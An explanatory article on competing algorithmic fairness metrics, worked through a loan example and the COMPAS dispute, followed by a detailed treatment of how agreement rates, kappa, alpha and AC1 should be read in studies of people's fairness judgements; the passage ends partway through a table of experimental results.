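# Disagreement about which algorithmic fairness metrics are fair, and how to read agreement rates

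## How the same results can be fair by one metric and unfair by another

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how software treats people when it makes or informs decisions about them, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. A fairness metric is a number, computed from a model's decisions, that measures how differently the model treats groups or similar individuals. A fairness criterion adds a requirement to a metric, for example that the gap between two groups stay below 10 percentage points.

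The same decisions can look fair on one metric and unfair on another, and people who see the same figures often disagree about whether the system is fair. Researchers have reported this disagreement as percentages, such as the share of participants who picked a certain metric or whose choices matched it. To interpret such a percentage, readers need to know what the participants had to judge. A small example with made-up numbers can explain most of this.

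### Four counts and a base rate

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. In Group A, 60 would repay, and in Group B, 30 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome, here repayment, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. In Group A, the model approves 48 of the 60 applicants who would repay and 8 of the 40 who would default. In Group B, it approves 24 of the 30 who would repay and 14 of the 70 who would default.

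Statisticians lay such results out in a confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect decisions:

| | A: approved | A: refused | B: approved | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 48 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Would default | 8 | 32 | 14 | 56 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 38 | 62 |

An approval counts as a "positive" decision here. Approved applicants who would repay are true positives (TP), and approved applicants who would default are false positives (FP). Refused applicants who would have repaid are false negatives (FN), and refused applicants who would have defaulted are true negatives (TN). A real bank can't count the false and true negatives directly, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate them, and errors in those estimates affect any metric that uses them.

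### The metrics

Most group metrics take one rate from this table, work it out for each group and compare the results.

| Metric | Rate to compare | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (statistical parity) | Approval rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 56% | 38% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | TPR and false positive rate (FPR) | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
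| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approvals that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 63% |
| Accuracy equality | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all applicants | 80% | 80% |

In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay a loan and 20% of those who would default, and it is right about 80% of people overall. By those measures it treats the groups identically. But Group A gets 56 loans and Group B gets 38, and approved applicants in Group B are much more likely to default.

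Different people have reason to care about different rows. An applicant who would repay wants the same chance of a loan as any other applicant who would repay, which is equal opportunity. Equalized odds also covers applicants who would default, which matters when a wrong approval harms the bank or a borrower who cannot keep up the payments. Someone who thinks past discrimination caused the gap in repayment may prefer demographic parity, which compares only approval rates, regardless of who would repay. A loan officer who handles approved applications may want approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay, which is predictive parity.

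Group A also has grounds for complaint. Of its 44 refused applicants, 12 (27%) would have repaid, compared with 6 of 62 (10%) in Group B. A refusal is more often a mistake in Group A, even though applicants who would repay are equally likely to be refused in both groups.

Conditional statistical parity requires demographic parity among people who are alike on some factor that the evaluator accepts as legitimate, such as savings. Suppose that 80 applicants in Group A and 40 in Group B have savings above a certain mark, and that the model approves 65% of these savers and 20% of everyone else, regardless of group. That gives 52 + 4 = 56 approvals in Group A and 26 + 12 = 38 in Group B. Conditional statistical parity holds exactly, even though the 18-point gap in approvals remains. Whether this excuses the gap depends on whether savings are a fair basis for lending.

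Other metrics concern individuals. Counterfactual fairness holds when changing a person's protected feature, such as gender, would not change the decision. Studies with users test this by changing only that feature. Consistency is the degree to which similar people get the same decision, usually measured by comparing each applicant with the few who are most similar. The table of counts doesn't show either metric. A model that never receives an applicant's group as an input automatically passes the counterfactual test used in these studies, but it can still approve 56 applicants from one group and 38 from the other.

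### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

One might hope that a better model would bring every row of the table level. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this fails when base rates differ. The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Write p for a group's base rate and FNR for its false negative rate, the share of good payers whom the model refuses. Then, in a group of N applicants:

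- pN people would repay, and the model approves a share 1 − FNR of them, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
- Wrong approvals stand to right ones as 1 − PPV stands to PPV, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- (1 − p)N people would default, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Putting the first two lines into the third gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The example obeys it. For Group A, 60/40 × 8/48 × 0.8 = 0.20. For Group B, 30/70 × 14/24 × 0.8 = 0.20.

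If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the last two factors are equal, but the first is 1.5 for Group A and about 0.43 for Group B, so the false positive rates have to differ by a factor of 3.5. For Group B's approvals to be right as often as Group A's, with 24 good payers still approved, the model could wrongly approve only 4 Group B applicants instead of 14. Group B's false positive rate would fall from 20% to just under 6% while Group A's stayed at 20%. Equal opportunity and predictive parity would both hold, but equalized odds would not. Predictive parity and equalized odds can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model is extreme, such as one that never approves a defaulter.

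The reason is easier to see in odds. Before the model runs, the odds that an applicant will repay are 60 to 40 in Group A and 30 to 70 in Group B. In both groups, a good payer is four times as likely as a defaulter to get a loan (80% against 20%), so an approval multiplies the odds of repayment by four. Group A's odds rise to 6 to 1, while Group B's rise to only 12 to 7. An approval is equally informative about both groups, but approved applicants in Group A are more likely to repay because their group's odds were higher to begin with.

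Demographic parity faces the same obstacle. A group's approval rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, their approval rates can match only when their base rates do. If the bank approves 56 people in Group B as well, at least 26 of those loans would go to defaulters, because only 30 people in the group would repay. At most 54% of the approvals would be right. If the bank instead cuts Group A to 38 approvals, it has to refuse at least 22 people who would repay.

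None of this depends on how the model works inside. The same identity binds a human loan officer who produces the same counts.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. It counted any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and, for most of the analysis, a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among defendants who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black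 defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion on the grounds of predictive parity. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend, so such a score indicated roughly the same risk for both groups. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the original analysis. Chouldechova examined the data and found that both sides had calculated correctly. COMPAS came close to predictive parity, but its error rates differed widely between the two groups. This imbalance persisted at a much higher cut-off for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics had considered too low.

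Unlike in the loan example, a "positive" prediction here is unfavourable, and a false positive is a person wrongly labelled dangerous. If a low score is treated as the favourable decision, ProPublica's main complaint is about equal opportunity. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 77% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 55% of Black defendants.

ProPublica's counts give base rates of 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454), and with them the identity reproduces the disputed false positive rates:

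- Black defendants: 1,901/1,795 × 805/1,369 × 0.72 = 0.45
- White defendants: 966/1,488 × 349/505 × 0.52 = 0.23

It also splits the near-doubling into parts. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of about 1.6. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders (72% against 52%), which contributes a further factor of 1.4. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants partly offsets these increases. This breakdown doesn't identify causes, but it shows that base rates alone would have produced a sizeable gap even if the other two quantities had been equal across the groups.

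ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes how four groups of scholars, working separately, reached the same impossibility result. One group included Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who had first hoped to reduce the false findings while keeping the score's predictive value. Chouldechova instead reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. High-risk predictions were then still correct 59% of the time for white defendants, but the figure for Black defendants rose from 63% to 69%, which widened the gap in predictive value from 4 points to 10.

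Both sides' figures rely on arrest records, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate is too high in the data, and every metric that depends on who actually reoffended is also inaccurate. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the outcome, though Chouldechova set it aside for COMPAS because she found it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

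### One metric, two sizes of gap

People who agree on a metric can still disagree about the size of the gap, depending on whether they measure it as a difference or a ratio. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a risk score with a false positive rate of 2% for Black defendants and 1% for white defendants. The difference of one percentage point sounds negligible, but the ratio of two to one means that a Black defendant who will not reoffend is twice as likely as a white one to be wrongly labeled high risk.

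The relative gap, defined as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, equals the difference divided by the larger rate. A one-point difference is therefore a relative gap of 50% when the rates are 2% and 1%, but about 2% when they are 41% and 40%. A limit on the relative gap also limits the difference, whereas two rates with a small difference can have almost any ratio. Largely for this reason, Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They also asked five teams that had used one of the two measures in published work why they chose it. All five had used the difference, simply because earlier papers had.

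Their recommendation has a drawback, because a ratio depends on whether one counts errors or successes. False positive rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 2, but the same results expressed as correct-rejection rates are 98% and 99%, which have a ratio of 0.99. The difference is one percentage point in both cases.

Someone also has to choose a fairness threshold, the largest departure from equality that still counts as fair. A well-known threshold for ratios is the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978 and is part of the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

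The rule covers employment, not lending, but the same calculation can be applied to loans. Group B's approval rate divided by Group A's is 38/56 = 0.68, so the loan model would fail. The same decisions would pass a test that allowed a difference of up to 20 percentage points, since 56 − 38 = 18.

If Group A keeps its 56 approvals, Group B would need 45 to reach four-fifths of that number, seven more than it has. Only six of Group B's good payers are still without a loan. If the model approved all six, equal opportunity would fail, because every good payer in Group B would be approved but only 80% of those in Group A. If all seven new approvals went to defaulters, equal opportunity would still hold, but Group B's false positive rate would rise to 30%, against 20% for Group A. Any combination of seven new approvals would make the groups differ in at least one of these two rates.

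The guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If two groups had equal underlying approval rates, a gap as large as the one between 56 and 38 approvals out of 100 would occur in about one in a hundred samples. Approvals of 6 and 4 out of 10 have nearly the same ratio but could easily be due to chance. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned as of July 2026 to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November, though the statute behind them would stay in force.

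### Conflict between metrics, disagreement between people

The conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds comes from the counts and exists regardless of anyone's opinion. It is separate from disagreement among evaluators, the people who judge whether a metric, a metric value or a model is fair.

Conflict between metrics and disagreement between people can each occur without the other. Suppose that everyone with a stake in the bank's model, from the applicants to the regulator, cares only about equal opportunity. The metrics still conflict in the loan example, but everyone agrees on which one matters. Now suppose that both groups have a base rate of 50%, and that the model approves 40 of the 50 good payers and 10 of the 50 defaulters in each. Every rate in the table of metrics is then the same for both groups. People can still disagree about whether these are the right two groups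 to compare, whether the bank should lend to so many people who will default, or whether a model should make the decision at all. Chouldechova warned that fairness is a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one", and people choose different metrics when researchers ask them to pick one.

A bank cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when the two groups have base rates of 60% and 30% and its model makes some mistakes. An evaluator may still endorse both metrics when separate questions describe them, without sensing a contradiction, because each sounds reasonable alone.

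## What a percentage of agreement measures

An evaluator who endorses two conflicting metrics in separate questions counts as a supporter of both. If the same evaluator has to pick one, the other loses a supporter, even though the evaluator's views haven't changed. Researchers may report either result as a rate of agreement. They also use "agreement" to mean how well a metric predicts one person's verdicts, or how often evaluators give the same answer.

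| Rate | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice share | People who pick the metric / people asked | How popular a metric is among the options on offer |
| Endorsement share | People who call a given value fair / people asked | How acceptable one result is |
| Match rate | Cases where a person's verdict equals the metric's / cases that person judged | How well a metric predicts one person |
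| Pairwise agreement | Pairs of evaluators who give the same answer / all pairs | How alike the evaluators' answers are |

Unlike choice shares, where each person picks one metric, endorsement shares need not add up to 100%, because one person can endorse several metrics. If 80 of 100 people call a model with equal true positive rates fair, and 75 of the same 100 call a model with equal predictive values fair, at least 55 call both fair.

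A match rate describes one person, but studies often average it across people. An average of 80% could mean that everyone matches the metric in 80% of cases. It could also mean that 60 out of 100 people match it in every case, while the other 40 match it half the time, as they would by tossing a coin.

Pairwise agreement is usually lower than the majority's share. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a result fair and 40 call it unfair. The 60 form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 agreeing pairs, and the 40 form another 780, so 2,550 of the 4,950 pairs agree, or 51.5%. In general, if x of n people say "fair", the rate is [x(x − 1) + (n − x)(n − x − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

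This rate also has a minimum. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), a paper on measuring agreement between people who label data, gives it as (n − 2) / (2(n − 1)) for a yes-or-no question when the number of people, n, is even. For 100 people that is 49.5%, so 51.5% is almost as low as the rate can go. A majority of 80 gives 68%, and a majority of 90 gives 82%.

### Sampling intervals

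The 60% describes the 100 people who answered. If they are a random sample, a 95% interval gives a range of plausible values for the population they came from. One standard formula, Wilson's, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share and z is 1.96. For 60 of 100 it runs from about 50% to 69%, so the sample barely rules out an even split. The same 60% would have an interval of 39% to 78% with 20 people, and 57% to 63% with 1,000.

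If a share p of a large population says "fair", two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% when p is 50%, and 57% when p is 69%. Treating the 4,950 pairs among 100 people as independent observations would give a margin of error of only 1.4 points, which is far too small because each person appears in 99 of the pairs.

A similar mistake is possible when 100 people judge 20 cases each. The study has 2,000 verdicts, but one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If any two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 verdicts give about as much information on the overall rate as 300 independent ones, since 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 300.

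These intervals account only for random sampling error. A survey of a thousand paid online workers can produce a narrow interval around an agreement rate that would not hold among loan applicants.

### Cases that separate the metrics

A high match rate is weak evidence that a person follows a metric if a rival metric would have given mostly the same verdicts. Suppose metrics X and Y, each with its own threshold, give the same verdict on 16 of 20 models. A person who follows Y exactly will then have an 80% match rate with X. Only the other four models can show which metric the person follows.

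Four models are few enough that someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of siding with Y on all of them. With ten such models, a guesser's chance of siding with Y on at least nine is only about 1%. A study that assigns each participant to the best-fitting metric therefore has to check how it would classify guessers, because some metric will always fit their answers best.

The loan example can provide cases that distinguish three fairness criteria. Suppose each criterion allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. The original model fails only demographic parity, because the groups' approval rates differ by 18 points. Approving seven more Group B applicants who would default would narrow that gap to 11 points but create a 10-point gap in false positive rates.

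| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Seven more loans to Group B defaulters | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |

An evaluator's answers match equal opportunity if they call both models fair, demographic parity if they call both unfair, and equalized odds if they call only the original fair. Calling only the second model fair matches none of the three metrics.

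Even a perfect fit doesn't reveal the evaluator's reasons. Someone may reject the second model because the bank loses money on it, without comparing false positive rates. A study can also misread an evaluator by assuming the wrong threshold. A person who cares only about demographic parity but tolerates a 20-point gap would call both models fair, and a study that assumed the 5-point threshold would misclassify them as following equal opportunity.

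Match rates also need a baseline. If 14 of the 20 models are unfair according to X, a participant who presses "unfair" every time matches X on 70% of them.

### Correcting for chance

Evaluators who press the same button most of the time will agree often, whatever the cases are. Chance-corrected coefficients are an attempt to subtract this kind of agreement. Most have the form

(Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

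where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement that a model of chance predicts. The result is 1 if evaluators always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as the chance model predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. The coefficients differ mainly in their chance model.

Cohen's kappa compares how often two evaluators agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how frequently each one uses each answer. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items and agree on six. Meg answers "1" twice and Owen four times. If they answered independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56% of items on average. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09, so their 60% agreement is hardly more than chance would produce.

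Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement within items and Dₑ is the disagreement one would get by pairing answers at random from the pool of all answers. For Meg and Owen it is 0.095. Alpha can handle any number of evaluators, missing answers, and graded ratings in which a small disagreement counts for less than a large one. Graded ratings, such as fairness ratings from 1 to 5, require a decision about how to treat the scale. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.74 when treated as unordered categories and 0.85 when treated as numbers with equal steps.

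Gwet's AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that evaluators guess on some items and know the answer on the rest, and that two answers agree half the time when at least one is a guess. If p is the average share of "fair" answers, Gwet estimates the probability of guessing as 4p(1 − p), which is highest when the answers split evenly and falls as the split becomes more lopsided. Chance agreement is half of that, 2p(1 − p). The assumption is reasonable for a doctor who is sure about most patients and guesses at random on the others. It is less suitable for participants who say "fair" by default, because their guesses are lopsided too.

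These coefficients are of little use when a study's participants answer only one question. Alpha compares disagreement within items with disagreement across the whole pool of answers, and with one item the two are the same. For the 60 to 40 split both are 48.5%, so alpha is 0. A split of 99 to 1 also gives 0, and if everybody agrees the formula becomes 0/0. Krippendorff notes that alpha is zero when observers cannot tell items apart, and they cannot do so when there is only one. AC1 does produce a number for a single item, but that number only restates the split. A survey in which each person picks one metric once can report the share of people who chose each metric and compare it with guessing, which would give each of three options about 33%. It needs several items to report useful chance-corrected agreement.

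### How 90% agreement can give a kappa near zero

Suppose two evaluators judge 100 models. Both call 90 of them fair, and they disagree on the other ten, with each calling five fair. Their agreement rate is 90%. Each says "fair" 95% of the time, so if their answers were independent, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of models. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095 = −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through the same table and report an AC1 of 0.89.

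Two comparisons help to explain this:

| 100 models | Both "fair" | One "fair", one "unfair" | Both "unfair" | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided verdicts | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Balanced verdicts | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Independent guessers who say "fair" 95% of the time (expected counts) | 90.25 | 9.5 | 0.25 | 90.5% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

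Statisticians call the low kappa for lopsided verdicts the kappa paradox, but it reflects a real disagreement, because whenever one evaluator calls a model unfair, the other calls it fair. Cicchetti and Feinstein, who helped identify the paradox, proposed measuring agreement separately for each answer. Agreement on "fair" is 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 10) = 95%, and agreement on "unfair" is zero.

AC1 avoids the low value, but Menzner and Leidner point out that it can be positive even when evaluators answer independently, if they lean the same way. The guessers in the last row never look at the models, yet they score slightly higher on AC1 than the evaluators in the first row.

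Several papers from 2026 report the pattern in real data. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on software that extracts reasoning from court decisions, two annotators gave a summary's form the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, compared human and language-model judgments of whether an answer covered each part of a question. GPT-4o agreed with the humans in 91.9% of comparisons, with an AC1 of 0.91 and a kappa of 0.00. GPT-6 Astra agreed in 84.9%, with an AC1 of 0.82 and a kappa of −0.08.

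GPT-4o's kappa is zero because it labelled every sampled item as covered. If one evaluator always gives the same answer, observed and chance agreement both equal the other evaluator's rate of giving that answer, so kappa must be zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) also reports a kappa of 0.000 where one annotator chose the dominant answer throughout. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The second zero can only be a convention, because when agreement is complete, kappa is either 1 or, if all the scores are the same, 0/0, which is undefined.

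These papers mostly treat AC1, or its version for graded scores, as the better guide. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) instead favors kappa. It compares the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 cases of commercial recommendation. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but both companies' models failed at the first stage about 96% to 97% of the time, so the stages would have matched in about 93% of cases even if the failures were independent. Kappa was 0.29, which the paper calls the more honest figure.

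Which measure is most useful depends on the question. A bank that wants to know how often two reviewers will give the same verdict on models like these can use the raw 90%. If it wants to know whether the reviewers can recognize an unfair model, the kappa of −0.05 signals a possible problem that the AC1 of 0.89 does not. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance and report it with the raw agreement, the frequency of each answer and at least one alternative coefficient.

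Verbal labels for kappa can add to the confusion, because one common scale uses "fair" for values between 0.21 and 0.40. The word describes the strength of agreement, not fairness. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable.

The choice of cases can change every one of these figures. Suppose two evaluators judge 20 contested models. They both call five fair and another five unfair, and they disagree on the other ten, with each evaluator calling a different five fair. Raw agreement is 50% and kappa is 0. If the researchers add 30 models that both evaluators find plainly fair, raw agreement rises to 80% and kappa to 0.38, although the evaluators still disagree on half of the contested models.

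Kappa can also be higher when evaluators lean in opposite directions. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, raters agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says "yes" to 60 items and the other to 70, but 0.26 when they say "yes" to 60 and 30, because chance agreement is lower. If one evaluator tolerates much larger gaps than another, kappa may therefore be higher than it would be for two evaluators with similar thresholds and the same raw agreement.

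### Firm camps and guessers

Chance correction compares evaluators with each other, so it cannot show whether an individual would give the same answer again. Each of the four populations below would be expected to produce 60 "fair" answers out of 100, and about 52% of pairs of evaluators would agree.

| 100 people | Same answer when asked twice | Share of disagreement that is stable |
|---|---|---|
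| 60 always say "fair", 40 always say "unfair" | 100% | 100% |
| 40 always say "fair", 20 always say "unfair", 40 toss a coin | 80% | 58% |
| 20 always say "fair", 80 toss a coin | 60% | 17% |
| Everyone says "fair" with a probability of 60% | 52% | 0% |

The last column shows the share of disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. Two random people from a large population with a 60 to 40 split disagree 48% of the time. In the second row, people disagree with their own earlier answer 20% of the time. Subtracting 20 from 48 leaves 28 points for lasting differences, which is 58% of the total disagreement. It takes a second round of answers to distinguish the two firm camps from the crowd of guessers.

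When researchers repeat a question to check consistency, people may remember their first answer and give it again to seem consistent, so a researcher might wait before asking again, or rename the groups and rearrange the figures. People can also change their minds for good reasons. A participant who always presses the left-hand button may give matching answers without judging fairness, so repeated questions work best with shuffled options and cases where the metrics favor different answers.

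van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used repetition in this way, with four language models in place of people. They first gave each model the same everyday dilemmas three times and found that it disagreed with itself on 4% to 13% of them. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, largely within that range, so the edits had little clear effect. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changes to the instructions mattered even more: verdicts under two structured formats matched only 67.6% of the time. These numbers don't carry over to human evaluators, but the method does. Without a measure of how often people contradict themselves, a researcher cannot tell whether a new wording or a new group of participants has changed anything.

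### Disagreement as noise and as information

Researchers who label data have traditionally treated disagreement as error. They assume that evaluators are all trying to find the same correct answer, so pooling their answers cancels out the mistakes. If there is one correct answer and each of 100 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if 60 people disagree with the other 40 because they have different priorities, a majority vote only identifies the larger group.

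In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures for language data, James (2026) notes that low agreement can be a sign of unclear instructions or poor training, but can also arise because the task is subjective. Fairness metrics are easy to confuse. "80% of the people who would repay get a loan" and "80% of the people who get a loan would repay" sound alike, but the first concerns equal opportunity and the second predictive parity. An evaluator who mixes them up will support the wrong metric. A clearer explanation might remove disagreement caused by this mistake, but not disagreement between people who understand both statements and differ about which one matters.

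The best evidence in these sources that disagreement can carry information comes from outside fairness research. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had experts score about 300 product ideas. Alpha was often close to zero and sometimes negative, which could have meant the scores were mostly random. They then asked language models to predict an expert's scores from examples. Models given the expert's own earlier scores usually came closer than models given other experts' scores. Random scores would give no such advantage, so the experts must have had some consistent scoring habits of their own.

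However, experts can score consistently out of habit, without having a considered opinion. Some of the experts scored more strictly than others. On a scale from 1 to 5, that may only reflect how people use numbers, but in a judgement of fairness it may reflect a real disagreement about the largest acceptable gap.

Hirota and colleagues also argue that the experts shared some structure because they agreed more on which ideas were above average than on exact scores. This part of the case is weaker because of how they measured overlap. They divided the number of ideas that both experts picked by the number that either picked, and two people who each chose half the ideas at random would score about 0.33. Some of the reported overlaps, such as 0.33 and 0.42, are close to that. Unlike alpha, this measure isn't corrected for chance, so a higher overlap doesn't by itself show more agreement.

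Extra information can reduce disagreement without showing what kind of disagreement it was. Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, found that specialists in educational software agreed more about which chatbot answers were best after seeing metrics of the answers' trustworthiness. The metrics may have drawn attention to problems the specialists had missed. They may also have given everyone the same cue, which would raise agreement even if the cue was misleading.

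Most sets of fairness judgements probably contain both noise and real differences of opinion. Comprehension checks and repeated questions can help estimate how much there is of each. An analyst who assumes that all disagreement is of one kind risks dismissing a minority's stable view as noise or counting misreadings as differences in values.

### What to report beside the rate

To interpret an agreement rate, a reader needs the exact question and the figures that participants saw. For example, a person may choose one model when asked "Which of these two models is fairer?" but answer "no" for both when asked "Is this model fair?"

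The percentage depends just as much on the answer options. Suppose 45 people call a model fair, 30 call it unfair and 25 are unsure. Then 45% of all participants called the model fair, but a report can give the figure as 60% by counting only those with an opinion. When participants choose between metrics, the list may also leave some out, so a metric's share shows only its popularity among those listed.

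The report should state how many people answered, who they were, how the researchers recruited them, how many cases there were, and on how many of those cases the metrics differ. The chance level is about 33% for a choice among three metrics, and 50% for the match rate of someone who tosses a coin to choose between two verdicts. For pairwise agreement, it depends on the chance model, which the report should name.

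Readers need to know two kinds of spread, the sampling interval around the rate and the variation among people or groups that an average hides. James likewise recommends reporting confidence intervals and describing the raters, the missing answers and how often each label occurs.

A usable report of the 60% above might read: "We showed approval rates of 56% and 38% to 100 randomly chosen loan applicants and asked them to call the model fair or unfair, or say they were unsure. Sixty said fair and 40 unfair (95% interval for fair: 50% to 69%). Random answers would average 33% fair. Of all pairs of participants, 51.5% agreed. Two weeks later, 80% of participants gave the same answer again."

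## Experiments that infer a preferred metric from choices between models

Some researchers show participants two models, ask which is fairer or more discriminatory, and work out which fairness metric best fits the answers. Participants don't need to know any statistics, which is useful because few people outside the field have a settled opinion about false negative rates. However, the researchers choose which metrics to compare, which pairs of models to show and how to display them, and each of these choices can affect which metric fits best.

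### Twenty choices and four metrics

For *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One hundred people judged algorithms that predict whether defendants will reoffend, and another hundred judged algorithms that predict skin cancer.

Each test showed pictures of ten people, with colours marking their race and gender. The true outcomes and the predictions of two algorithms appeared below the pictures, and the two algorithms always had the same overall accuracy. The participant chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory and explained the choice in a text box. Each participant took up to 20 tests, each with a new pair of algorithms.

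The researchers compared the answers with four metrics. In the crime scenario, a "positive" prediction means that the algorithm expects a person to reoffend.

| Metric | What has to be equal across groups | Uses the true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people predicted to reoffend | No |
| Error parity (accuracy equality) | Share of predictions that are wrong | Yes |
| False discovery parity (predictive parity) | Share of predicted reoffenders who did not reoffend | Yes |
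| False negative parity | Share of actual reoffenders predicted not to reoffend | Yes |

For each metric, the software measured how unequal each algorithm's rates were across groups, using the index

E = (1/2n) × Σ[(b/μ)² − 1],

where b is a group's rate, μ is the average of the groups' rates and n is the number of groups. The index is zero when all the rates are equal. The model of behaviour assumes that a participant who follows a metric will usually name the algorithm with the higher index on that metric, but will sometimes slip. The probability of naming algorithm 1 is e^E₁ / (e^E₁ + e^E₂).

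Suppose the groups are the four combinations of race and gender. Algorithm 1 predicts reoffending only for members of one group, while algorithm 2 predicts it equally often in all four. Under demographic parity, their indices are 1.5 and 0, so someone who follows that metric would have an 82% chance of naming algorithm 1.

The software starts by giving each metric a probability of 25%. After each answer, it multiplies each metric's probability by the chance of that answer under the metric, then rescales the four results to add up to 100%. If the two algorithms above score equally on the other three metrics, the answer "algorithm 1" has a 50% chance under each of those metrics. That answer would raise demographic parity's probability from 25% to 35% and lower the others to about 22% each. Six such answers in a row would raise it to 86%.

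Most of the 9,262 possible tests would have revealed little about which metric a participant followed, so the software chose each new test to separate the metrics as much as possible. It picked the test with the largest expected increase in the sum of the four metrics' squared probabilities, which is 0.25 when all four are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. In simulations, identifying a participant's metric with high probability took at least 600 answers with randomly ordered tests and about 20 with this adaptive method.

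Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched to a metric if that metric's final probability was above 80%. They also ran two smaller versions in which a drop-down menu showed the size of each disparity, so that participants didn't have to calculate it.

| Version | Crime risk | Skin cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Four metrics, text box (100 people per scenario) | Demographic parity 80%, other metrics 6%, no match 14% | Demographic parity 73%, other metrics 3%, no match 24% |
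| Four metrics, disparities displayed (20 per scenario) | Demographic parity 17 of 20 | Demographic parity 9 of 20 |
| Demographic parity removed, two metrics added, disparities displayed (50 per scenario) | False positive parity 32%, false negative parity 18%, no match 50% | Error parity 28%, false positive parity 18%, false discovery parity 2%, no match 52% |

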